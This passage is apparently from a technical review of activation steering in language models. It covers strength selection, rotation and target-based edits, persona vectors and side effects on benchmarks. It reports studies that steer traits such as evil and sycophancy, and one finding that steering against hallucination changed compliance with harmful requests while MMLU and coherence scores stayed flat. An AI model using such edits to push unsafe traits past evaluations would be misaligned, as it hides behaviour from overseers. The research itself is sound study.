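But the argument doesn't hold for every model. Aparin and Gaintseva found a similar variation in length of 6% to 9% in Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma 2 9B. Even where lengths are similar, rotation is not reliably gentler than addition. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* compares SphericalSteer with Rimsky and colleagues' addition method on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Lower is better in every column.

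| Model | Toxicity, no edit | Toxicity, addition | Toxicity, rotation | Perplexity, no edit | Perplexity, addition | Perplexity, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.255 | 0.076 | 0.147 | 15.4 | 75.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.207 | 0.167 | 0.099 | 18.5 | 18.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.123 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.194 | 0.119 | 0.129 | 22.2 | 28.2 | 68.5 |

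On the first three models, whichever edit reduced toxicity more also raised perplexity more, so the differences may come from the strength of the edit. On Qwen2.5, rotation was worse on both measures. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, SphericalSteer raised the share of truthful answers from 45.1% to 86.9% but lowered the share of informative answers from 97.6% to 76.0%. With addition, 68.1% of answers were truthful and 92.6% were informative.

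There is also direct evidence that models respond to length. When Stoehr and colleagues trained ordinary steering vectors several times on GPT-2-XL, the vectors pointed in different directions each time, but the changes in length were more consistent across runs. They also flipped answers by multiplying activations by learned factors, which change only the length when they are positive. Some of the factors may have been negative, so length may not explain every flipped answer. Still, an edit that always restores the original length cannot strengthen or weaken a component as a whole.

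## How is a strength chosen when no weights are learned?

Researchers usually choose a strength by trying several values on validation data and keeping the best one. Theory can rule out strengths that are too high, but the best value differs between behaviours, models and layers. It also depends on how much text quality a user will give up. Rules that adapt the edit to each activation can keep text more coherent, but they still have settings to tune.

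### Trying several values

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*. Their method, USteer, pushes activations in the direction that most increases the model's confidence in its next token. For each set of questions, they tried nine strengths from 0.1 to 0.9 on validation data. On commonsense questions, the best strength was 0.2 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.9 for Qwen2.5 3B. Since 0.9 was the highest value they tried, an even stronger edit might have worked better on Qwen. One set of maths questions needed a finer search on Llama, where the best strength was 0.03.

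A strength means little without the length of the activation it acts on. In a test of sycophancy, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses strengths up to 5,000 for a Gemma model and up to 500 for a Qwen model, whose activations are shorter at the edited layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by making the push a fraction of the activation's own length:

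o + s|o|v

Here v has length 1. With s = 0.2, an activation of length 5 shifts by 1, and an activation of length 50 shifts by 10. The paper can therefore sweep s from 0 to 1 in every layer and model, although the best value can still differ between them.

Choosing the strength on the test questions would inflate the results, so *Playing Devil's Advocate* splits its questions in half and tunes on one half. It repeats this for five random splits and keeps the most common choice. At each strength, it compares the real vector with ten random ones, and it picks the strength where the real vector's effect differs most from the random vectors' average. This subtracts the effect that any vector would have at that strength. The comparison doesn't account for whether steering has damaged the model's answers, which the paper checks separately.

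### Scaling the push at each head

In inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues scale the push to each head. The edit is

o + sσv

where v has length 1 and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along v. With s = 5, a head with σ = 0.5 moves by 2.5, and a head with σ = 2 moves by 10. A head whose output normally varies little therefore gets a small push. Li and colleagues use one s for all the selected heads. They found s and the number of heads with a sweep, and say they have no theoretical argument for the best values.

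The spread of a head's outputs doesn't measure how strongly later layers respond to a change in them. Darm, Xie and Riccardi (2025), in *Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification*, found that heads in different layers still differed in sensitivity after scaling by σ, so they dropped it and tuned the strengths directly. Their task was to check whether a spacecraft design meets a written requirement, and Llama 3.1 8B answered yes too often, which could be dangerous in practice.

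The search gives every head in a layer the same strength and raises it until the model makes no false "yes" judgements on the validation examples, as long as the text stays coherent. It then lowers the strength to see whether the model can confirm more of the fulfilled requirements without new false positives. If a layer responds well, the search splits its heads into halves and repeats the process. Finally, it combines the best groups and tunes them again.

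The table shows some of the results. None of these edits produced a false "yes" in validation. Recall is the share of fulfilled requirements that the model confirmed.

| Edited heads | Strengths | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 14: head 24 | 24.9 | 25 |
| Layer 14: heads 21, 22, 24 | 5.6, 5.6, 13.5 | 30 |
| Layer 13: heads 7, 8; layer 14: head 24 | 3.6, 3.6, 12.1 | 22 |
| Layer 13: heads 7, 8; layer 14: heads 21, 22, 24 | 4.0, 4.0, 3.0, 3.0, 7.3 | 19 |

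The best strength for head 24 falls from 24.9 when it is the only edited head to 7.3 when four others are edited too. The best strength for a head therefore depends on which other heads are edited, and tuning heads one at a time would make the strengths too high when the edits are combined.

On 40 new requirements, half of them fulfilled, Darm and colleagues edited only head 24. They raised its strength to 32.4, the lowest value at which the model's answers stopped varying between runs in validation. The share of "yes" answers that were right rose from 56% to 93%, but recall fell from 97% to 25%. Taking the majority of six answers removed all false positives but lowered recall to 7%, or one or two of the 20 fulfilled requirements. With so few "yes" answers, the absence of false positives is weak evidence of reliability. The search also used only about 32 validation examples.

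### What happens as the strength grows

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out the effect of strength in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Every token belongs to one concept, and every context (the text so far) contains tokens from a single concept. A token is more likely to come next if it belongs to the same concept as the context. The model has no layers. It stores one vector for each context, which a matrix and a softmax turn into probabilities for the next token. The analysis assumes perfect training, so these probabilities match the data.

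The steering vector v is the usual difference of averages, here between contexts with and without the target concept. Under these assumptions, adding sv multiplies each token's probability by

e^(sM)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. M is the token's average log-probability after contexts with the concept, minus its average after contexts without it. The table applies this to three tokens with invented probabilities and values of M, where the target concept is joy. Adding the same constant to every M would change nothing.

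| Strength | "table", M = −1 (%) | "happy", M = 1 (%) | "ecstatic", M = 2 (%) | Joy in total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| 2 | 9 | 50 | 41 | 91 |
| 4 | under 0.1 | 14 | 86 | over 99.9 |

As the strength increases, the total probability of the concept rises along an S-shaped curve. The probabilities of most individual tokens, such as "happy", rise and then fall as tokens with a higher M overtake them. At a strength of 4, the concept is almost certain to appear, but the model would produce "ecstatic" most of the time.

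The cost to general performance starts small. For small strengths, cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rises by about

½ × (variance of M) × s²

The variance is over the tokens that the unedited model would produce, averaged over contexts. In the example it is about 0.41, so the rise is about 0.002 at s = 0.1 and about 0.008 at s = 0.2. Doubling a weak push quadruples the rise. The formula has no term proportional to s, so a very weak push causes almost no rise, but in this perfectly trained model even a weak push does some harm.

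In a real transformer, the damage eventually levels off. Normalisation limits the size of what each layer adds, while sv keeps growing with s. After the final normalisation, only the direction of v matters, so every prompt gets the same next-token probabilities. A strong enough addition at every prompt position therefore has the same drawback as full replacement.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U-shape around zero strength and flattened at extreme strengths. The share of responses that a judge model classified as expressing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except in some layers, where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down. The total probability of a concept can rise steadily in the simple model partly because that model isn't required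 to produce readable sentences.

### A cap and a quality budget

The theory suggests choosing a strength in two steps. The first is to find the highest strength before the model clearly degenerates, for example by giving nearly the same output to every prompt. The second is to pick the strength below that cap at which the model expresses the concept most often without losing more than a set amount of quality.

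All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Strength | Responses with the concept (%) | Rise in cross-entropy | Prompts with the same first word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 2 | 48 | 0.08 | 5 |
| 3 | 71 | 0.19 | 7 |
| 4 | 83 | 0.36 | 12 |
| 6 | 90 | 0.95 | 35 |
| 8 | 92 | 2.10 | 96 |

At a strength of 8, almost every prompt gets the same first word, so the cap is 6. If cross-entropy may rise by at most 0.2, strengths from 0 to 3 qualify, and 3 is the best of them. With a limit of 0.1, the choice would be 2. Either limit would also have excluded 8, so the cap mainly avoids detailed tests of higher strengths. The limit depends on what the model is for and doesn't come from the theory.

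A user who has a quality target can reach it without trying every strength. Heyman and Vandeputte use a binary search between 0 and 10. They test 5 first, then 7.5 if the text is more coherent than the target or 2.5 if it is less coherent, and so on. Ten halvings narrow the range to about 0.01. This works if coherence falls steadily as strength rises. Using the same search to find the strength that best expresses a trait could go wrong, because a low score can mean the strength is too low or too high.

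### Halfway between two tasks

Mixing weights don't change a model's behaviour in proportion either. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, recorded a vector for each of two tasks, as Hendel and colleagues do, and replaced the residual stream in Llama 3 8B with a blend of the two:

(1−α)t₁ + αt₂

In one experiment, the tasks were to copy the first or the second of two items, and in another, to translate a number into German or Italian. The blends gave some probability to the answers for both tasks, but these probabilities followed α less closely than the probabilities from prompts with examples of both tasks followed the proportion of examples. The blends also put more probability on irrelevant answers than the mixed prompts did, although in the translation experiment the two correct answers usually remained the most likely.

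Softmax alone could cause part of this. Suppose the score of the second answer minus that of the first rises linearly from −4 at α = 0 to 4 at α = 1. With only these two answers, the second has a probability of 12% at α = 0.25, 50% at α = 0.5 and 88% at α = 0.75, so a small change in α changes the probability most near α = 0.5. Softmax doesn't explain the extra irrelevant answers, which may appear because blending produces activations that don't occur when the model runs normally.

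### Steering towards a target

A fixed strength steers every token by the same amount, including tokens that already have the desired property. Linear-AcT partly avoids this by moving activations towards a fitted value, and Heyman and Vandeputte's PSR models learn a strength for each token by imitating a prompt. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed strength with two rules that are simpler than either method.

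They trained a linear classifier to separate activations from wanted and unwanted responses, such as honest and dishonest ones. The classifier provides a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m. The projection p = o · v shows which side of the boundary a token is on. The three rules change only this projection:

- Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) adds s times the gap between the average projections of wanted and unwanted responses.
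- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) leaves p alone if it is at or above m. Otherwise it sets p to the wanted average plus s standard deviations.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) also edits only tokens below m. It adds 2s(m − p), so s = 1 moves the token to its mirror image on the other side of the boundary.

Suppose the boundary is 2, the unwanted average is −1 and the wanted average is 5. The table shows where each rule moves three tokens.

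| Rule | Token at −1 | Token at 1.5 | Token at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwFC, s = 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| StTP, s = 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| StMP, s = 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |

SwFC pushes the token at 4 far past the wanted average, although that token needed no steering. StTP fully replaces each edited token's projection along a single direction, so it erases the differences between those projections but keeps the rest of each activation. StMP blends p with its mirror image when s is between 0 and 1, but the team used values from 1 to 4, which overshoot the mirror image.

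The team gave Llama 3.3 70B a harmful system prompt that told it either to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive towards people in distress. A judge model gave one score from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion and another for coherence. For each rule, the team chose the layer and strength with the highest trait score among settings that kept at least 90% of the normal coherence.

| Edit | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
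|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no edit | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Harmful system prompt, no edit | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Harmful prompt with SwFC | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Harmful prompt with StTP | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Harmful prompt with StMP | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

In single replies, a carefully tuned fixed strength did about as well as steering to a target. StTP and StMP kept replies more coherent than SwFC when steering for compassion, but not when steering for honesty. The difference was clearer over ten-turn emotional support conversations, where coherence declined with SwFC but held up with StTP and StMP. Replies were also most repetitive with SwFC and least repetitive with StMP. At strengths of 4 or more, SwFC increased the length of compassionate replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

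The target rules still require a sweep. The best strengths for honesty were 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP, each the highest value the team tried, so both rules might have scored higher with a wider range. The standard deviation comes from averages over whole responses, which vary much less than individual tokens, so a setting of 36 standard deviations is less extreme than it sounds. The team also appears to have chosen the settings on the same prompts it used for the reported results, which would make all the scores somewhat too high.

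The effect of steering also depends on which tokens are edited. These results come from steering every token, including those in the prompt. When SwFC steered only the response, with the same layer and strength, honesty fell from 75 to 38.

A token's position along v can be misleading if the prompt is unlike the examples used to build the edit. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* therefore sets the strength with two factors. The first reduces the push when the activation already points in the wanted direction. The second gradually reduces the push as the prompt becomes less similar to the examples, and turns the edit off if the prompt is less similar than every prompt in a reference set. Without the second factor, an unrelated prompt whose activation happened to point in the unwanted direction would get a strong push.

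### Acting only below a threshold

Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, use how strongly the model attends to an image while describing it, a signal with a more direct meaning. In 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 28% of the object words written with the least attention to the image named something that wasn't in the image, compared with about 9–12% of those written with more attention.

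Their method, BRACS, measures the average attention score of the image tokens before softmax. This score, h, is the dot product of the activation with a vector g, which the method can calculate from the image and the model's weights. If h falls below a threshold τ, BRACS adds the smallest vector that brings it back up:

o + s × ((τ − h) / |g|²) × g

Suppose g = (2, 1), τ = −5 and o = (−4, −2). The score h is then −10, which is 5 below the threshold. Since |g|² is also 5, s = 5/5 = 1, and BRACS adds (2, 1). The new activation, (−2, −1), has a score of −5. If the original score had been −5 or higher, BRACS would have changed nothing.

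BRACS lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 47.8% to 40.0% when the model always chose the most likely next token. The captions still mentioned 77.3% of the real objects, down from 78.9%, so shorter or vaguer captions can't explain much of the improvement.

The formula gives s a natural value of 1, which worked best in tests from 0.3 to 1.5, but the threshold τ now needs tuning. On a hard set of yes-or-no questions about objects, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 82.1 without an edit to 83.0 with τ = −5. It fell below the unedited score with τ = −6 (81.6) and τ = −3 (81.4). Jana and colleagues chose τ on these same questions, so the 0.9-point gain may be partly luck, but they used the same settings for the captions.

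On the hard questions, the threshold also left activations unchanged in only about 16% of the layers where BRACS could act. Steering regardless of the threshold changed 28 correct "yes" answers to "no", out of about 3,000 questions. Much of the method's benefit may therefore come from fitting the steering strength rather than from turning steering off.

### Differences between behaviours

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the range of working strengths varies, using 1.4 million steered responses. These cover 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters. A judge model labelled each response as under-steered, successful or over-steered. As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, but it peaked at different strengths for different concepts. The range that worked was narrow for some concepts and wide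 for others. Prompts also made a difference, but a smaller one.

How the vector was built changed the scale even more. On two of the models, vectors from a trained classifier needed strengths about 20 times as high as vectors computed as differences of averages. On the third model, Llama 3.2 3B, the classifier vectors needed less than a twentieth of the strength they needed on the other two. A strength reported in one paper is therefore a poor guide for another model or kind of vector.

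In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found a similar rise and fall in trait strength across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, while coherence fell steadily. Most behaviours peaked at low to moderate steering strengths, though a few formatting behaviours benefited from stronger steering. Imitations of public figures did worst and lost quality early. On average, they scored 51.4 out of 100 with steering and 89.1 with a prompt, while personality traits scored 90.8 and 87.9. This is probably because a fixed vector can shift the model's tone more easily than it can supply facts about the life of someone such as Marie Curie.

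The two studies' results for formatting differ. Bas and Novak put it among the behaviours with the highest peaks, while Fan and colleagues had the least success with surface features such as emojis and capital letters. The studies tested different features, and Fan and colleagues averaged their success rates over all strengths, so a behaviour with a high but narrow peak would score low.

Simple measurements of a vector don't predict the right strength. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how well the positive and negative examples were separated and how well steering worked. For a vegan persona, however, vectors built from more examples could be used at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

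The first few tokens of a steered response are more informative. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier that compares activations with and without the edit, up to the sixth token, and predicts whether the full response will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. Its macro-F1 score, which weights the three outcomes equally and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. Using these predictions to search for a strength gave nearly the best possible results without generating a full response for every candidate strength.

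## What does stronger steering cost on other tasks?

Steering can leave a model's accuracy on other tasks almost unchanged or eliminate most of it. The loss depends on where the edit is made, how many tokens it changes and how much control the user wants. Editing a few well-chosen attention heads usually keeps text more coherent than editing the residual stream, but it doesn't always preserve knowledge and reasoning better. A method can also look harmless on one common test and destructive on another.

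### What each test can miss

Researchers mostly use four kinds of test to look for side effects:

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and similar tests | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Broken text, if the model still picks the right option |
| Perplexity | How badly a model predicts text | Repetitive text, which is easy to predict |
| Judged coherence | Another model's rating of how clear a reply is | Factual errors in a well-written reply |
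| Reasoning accuracy | Correct final answers to problems such as those in GSM8K | Changes in tone or in which requests the model refuses |

Perplexity also means different things in different papers. Aparin and Gaintseva measured how badly the edited model predicts ordinary text, while Vu and Nguyen measured how badly the unedited model predicts the edited model's text. The second measure can rise simply because steering worked, since a reply in an unusual style is harder for the unedited model to predict.

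Trade-offs are hard to judge because side effects are measured on different scales. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines eleven measures of side effects and divides each change by the range of its scale. If a fluency rating out of 2 falls from 1.8 to 1.4, the loss is 0.2, the same as a fall from 60% to 40% on MMLU. Equal losses may still matter very differently to a user. For each concept, the paper's test suite uses the same examples for every method, which removes one source of chance differences.

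### Persona vectors and hidden side effects

Work on persona vectors shows how much the test results can differ. Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced these steering vectors for character traits in 2025. To build one, they write five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt that encourages a trait and one that discourages it. They combine the prompts with 20 questions to get 200 responses, then average the activations over each response's tokens. The persona vector is the difference between the averages for the two kinds of prompt.

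In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. As they increased the steering strength, replies became incoherent, and this happened sooner when they strengthened a trait than when they suppressed one. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, declined only after coherence did. On Qwen, perplexity rose by similar amounts in both directions, so it did not show that strengthening was more harmful.

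Herbster and colleagues found nearly the opposite on Llama 3.3 70B, where MMLU was the most sensitive of three general benchmarks. When they steered for honesty, the rule that moves activations to a target lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, while the rule that mirrors activations across a boundary lowered it by only about 3. The target rule caused such a large drop because ordinary text often fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the rule edited questions that needed no correction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found that MMLU scores fall as steering towards "evil" gets stronger.

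Differences in which tokens were steered may explain part of this disagreement. Herbster and colleagues steered every token, including those in the question, while Izawa and colleagues steered only the response. The answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, so steering only the response may affect few tokens. In that case, a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that steering doesn't harm longer answers.

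A model can change a lot and still score well on both MMLU and coherence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a second use of persona vectors, which is to add the vector while fine-tuning a model. The edit already supplies the trait during training, so there is less pressure on the weights to learn it. Users then run the model without the edit.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compared this preventative steering with a fine-tuned model and with ordinary steering, on two traits and three models. MMLU and coherence scores stayed essentially the same. But preventative steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench safety benchmark by 39 to 85 percentage points, far more than it reduced hallucination. Steering against sycophancy caused small shifts whose direction depended on the model and the safety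 benchmark. The MMLU and coherence scores would not have revealed a large shift toward more compliance with harmful requests either.

### The cost of feature steering

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger loss of accuracy. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire that turns a short instruction such as "be funny" into an edit. Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that separate them, and then chooses a value for each feature.

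The team tried 14 instructions on 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects, and asked the models to reason before answering. A judge model scored behaviour and coherence out of 5. The table compares Auto Steer with putting the instruction in the prompt.

| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B (%) | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
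| No instruction | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1 | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5 |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2 | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9 |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3 | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4 |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9 | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0 |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting, but accuracy was 20 points lower than with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B and 13.5 points lower on Llama 3.3 70B. Combining the two recovered some accuracy, but it was still much lower than with prompting alone.

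The loss of accuracy depended on the behaviour. On the smaller model, steering for conciseness left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering for humour lowered it to 32.2% and steering for educational, accessible answers lowered it to 24.7%, about chance level. The team counted any response without the required answer tag as wrong, so some of these errors may reflect unfinished or badly formatted answers rather than lost knowledge.

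Less coherent responses tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of about 0.3 between coherence and accuracy on both models. Responses with coherence scores near 1 were correct 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for those with scores of 5. But this correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether individual responses were correct, so a coherence score is a poor substitute for an accuracy test.

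Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's default strength. Their results show what users of the default settings would get, but not that steering always lowers accuracy this much. Prompting barely changed behaviour on the 70-billion-parameter model, so a weaker edit might have matched prompting's effect with little loss of accuracy. A fair comparison would vary the steering strength and measure accuracy at equal levels of the target behaviour.

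### Attention outputs or the residual stream?

Izawa and colleagues expected that editing only the heads that produce a trait would disturb less unrelated information than editing the whole residual stream.

Izawa and colleagues call these heads style modulation heads. To find them, they calculated a persona vector for each head's output, applied the output projection, and took the dot product of the result with the vector for the layer's whole attention output. In each model, the same three heads in one layer stood out for every trait: heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama.

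To check the heads' role, the team prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, starting with those in layer 20. The traits weakened sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores remained stable. Zeroing random heads did not weaken the traits this way.

The team then compared edits at different sites over a range of strengths. The scores below are the average trait strength, out of 100, that each edit could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more. "Loser" is a persona defined by constant helplessness.

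| Edited site | Humour, Qwen | Loser, Llama | Hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three style modulation heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |

Across the six traits, each strengthened and suppressed, editing the three heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. But editing the whole attention output was no better than editing the residual stream after attention in two of the three columns above, so the benefit comes mainly from choosing the right heads.

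The three exceptions on Llama all involved strengthening a safety-related trait (evil, sycophancy or hallucination). For these traits, edits to the residual stream also sometimes reduced MMLU and IFEval scores less. Izawa and colleagues infer that harmful responses depend on more than style. For hallucination, the coherence score partly penalises the behaviour the edit is meant to produce, because the judge lowers the score when a reply contains invented facts.

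Style modulation heads also appeared in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, but they were spread across several layers. Editing three heads may therefore be less effective in these models.

Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, present STARS, a method that steers several attempts at the same task away from each other so that the answers vary more. One task was writing tests for computer programs, with 20 attempts per program. The team edited either the head outputs, before the output projection, or the MLP output. The results are for Gemma 1.1 2B. "Lines covered" is the share of a program's lines that at least one test runs.

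| Edit | Valid syntax (%) | Runs without errors (%) | Lines covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Attention, weak | 86.5 | 1.4 | 10.0 |
| Attention, strong | 79.8 | 3.8 | 34.8 |
| MLP, weak | 87.7 | 6.0 | 33.5 |
| MLP, strong | 26.4 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

The attention edit still worked under a push that ruined the MLP edit, but that doesn't mean it does less damage to other tasks. Tests generated with the weak MLP edit covered nearly as many lines of code as those generated with the strong attention edit, and more of them had valid syntax. With less random sampling, the strong attention edit's line coverage was up to 8 points higher, though its syntax was still worse. The comparison involves one small model, and each push scales with the activations at its own site, so "strong" doesn't mean the same amount of change in both places.

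A broader test also shows only a modest advantage for editing attention head outputs over editing the residual stream. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on four benchmarks of instruction following, science, common sense and maths. Average accuracy was 59.6% without an edit, 20.3% with Rimsky and colleagues' addition to the residual stream, and 26.4% with inference-time intervention on head outputs. The two edits strengthened three target behaviours about equally, but the residual-stream edit raised TruthfulQA scores 10 points more than the head-output edit did.

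These losses are close to a worst case because Luo and colleagues chose each strength to maximise the target behaviour, regardless of other tasks. They also applied inference-time intervention to every attention head, although Li and colleagues designed it for a selected few.

### How an edit builds up in the key-value cache

An edit to a token also changes the keys and values that later layers store for it. The model keeps these in its key-value cache and reuses them for every later token, even after the editing stops.

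This reuse can make a constant edit stronger as a response gets longer. Suppose an edit shifts every steered token by 1 unit along v, and the next layer's attention adds a fifth of the average shift in the tokens it reads. Early in a response, most of the attention goes to the unedited prompt, so it adds little. If half the attention later goes to equally shifted tokens, the total shift is 1.1, and if all of it does, the total is 1.2. If all of it does in five successive layers, the shift grows to 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Normalisation can limit this growth in a real model, but a strength that suits short replies can still be too high for a long conversation.

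*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) provides direct evidence that stored activations can influence later behaviour. Its experiments steered a model while it processed a passage, then turned steering off before the model made a choice. The passage's wording was the same at every steering strength, but the choice still depended on the strength, so the difference must have come from the cached activations. Zhu and Zhu found that a brief edit can affect an answer long after the edit stops. Cached activations could contribute to this effect, as could changes in the generated text.

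Herbster and colleagues saw coherence fall over ten-turn conversations with a fixed push, which is consistent with a build-up in the cache. But the model's earlier replies were also part of its input, so we can't tell from those conversations how much of the loss came from the cache and how much from the text.

Editing fewer tokens alters fewer cache entries. In Zhu and Zhu's tests on OLMo 3 7B, strengthening a whole-response edit improved safety only a little and substantially reduced accuracy. Gradually reducing the strength over the response sometimes gave more control than editing only one or five tokens, but it didn't consistently improve both control and accuracy.

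Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edit the cache itself. After processing the prompt normally, their method adds one steering vector to the stored keys and another to the stored values at a single position in every layer. The model doesn't recalculate these entries, so a change in one layer can't affect the stored entries at that position in the next. The edits still influence the keys and values of new tokens, so the effect can spread even though the method avoids repeated edits.

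Belitsky and colleagues used cache steering to make models reason step by step. It beat ordinary activation steering in 19 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by a few points or less. On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 78.3% without an edit, 78.7% with activation steering and 79.9% with cache steering. Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as generation without an edit, while activation steering took 15. But replies grew from 156 to 297 tokens on average, so a full answer took longer. The tests used single questions and measured the reasoning that the edit was meant to improve, so they give little evidence about side effects or long conversations.

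### Keeping attention on the relevant tokens

Steering can also do damage by drawing a model's attention away from the tokens it needs, a problem Luo and colleagues address. In one maths problem, a steered model answered that the price of a pizza was missing, although the prompt included it.

They studied edits that add sv to a head's queries. This changes a token's attention score by

s(v · k) / √d

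where k is the token's key and d is its length. If every score changes by the same amount, softmax gives the same weights as before. An edit therefore moves attention only when v · k differs between tokens.

A head usually concentrates on a few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens. Their method, SKOP, removes the part of the steering vector that most changes the balance between focus tokens and the rest:

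1. Run the model on ordinary questions and record the keys of the focus tokens and the other tokens for each head.
2. Find the main directions in which the keys of the two groups differ, enough to cover 90% of the squared differences.
3. Remove the steering vector's components along those directions, but only in the 20% of heads where the edit would disturb attention most.

Suppose the focus tokens have keys (6, 0) and (6, 2), and two other tokens have keys (0, 0) and (0, 2). With v = (−0.5, 1), a strength of 1 and no division by √d, the focus tokens' scores change by −3 and −1, while the others change by 0 and 2. Each focus token therefore loses 3 relative to the other token with the same second coordinate. The first coordinate accounts for about 95% of the squared differences between the groups, so SKOP removes it from v, leaving (0, 1). The scores then change by 0 and 2 in both groups.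 The edit still shifts attention within each group, but it no longer favours the less important tokens.

Luo and colleagues also tried suppressing attention shifts between all tokens. This preserved performance on other tasks but removed most of the steering effect, so steering through queries evidently depends on some of these shifts.

On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary query steering lowered average accuracy on the four benchmarks from 59.6% to 26.6%, while SKOP lowered it only to 55.5%. The two methods steered about equally well, with average scores of 2.61 for ordinary query steering and 2.60 for SKOP across three target behaviours, on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.83 without an edit. SKOP still reduced GSM8K accuracy from 75.2% to 66.6%. SADI, which builds a steering vector from each input, did better than SKOP on the TruthfulQA target (75.9% compared with 65.9%), but its average on the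 other benchmarks was only 45.4%.

The difference between ordinary query steering and SKOP grew with prompt length. In the next test, the model had to find a fact hidden in a long text while an edit made it put its answer in quotation marks. All figures are percentages.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Fact found, no edit | Fact found, query steering | Fact found, SKOP | Quotation marks, query steering | Quotation marks, SKOP |
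|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 88.5 | 84.6 |
| 4,000 | 99.8 | 89.1 | 95.0 | 65.5 | 79.8 |
| 16,000 | 97.8 | 72.6 | 88.2 | 36.4 | 71.6 |

This is good evidence that SKOP protects the model's use of long prompts, though only for one model and one formatting instruction. It doesn't show that SKOP prevents a build-up over many turns. Editing a layer's queries leaves that layer's keys and values unchanged, but it changes the head outputs, which affect the keys and values that later layers store.

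### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

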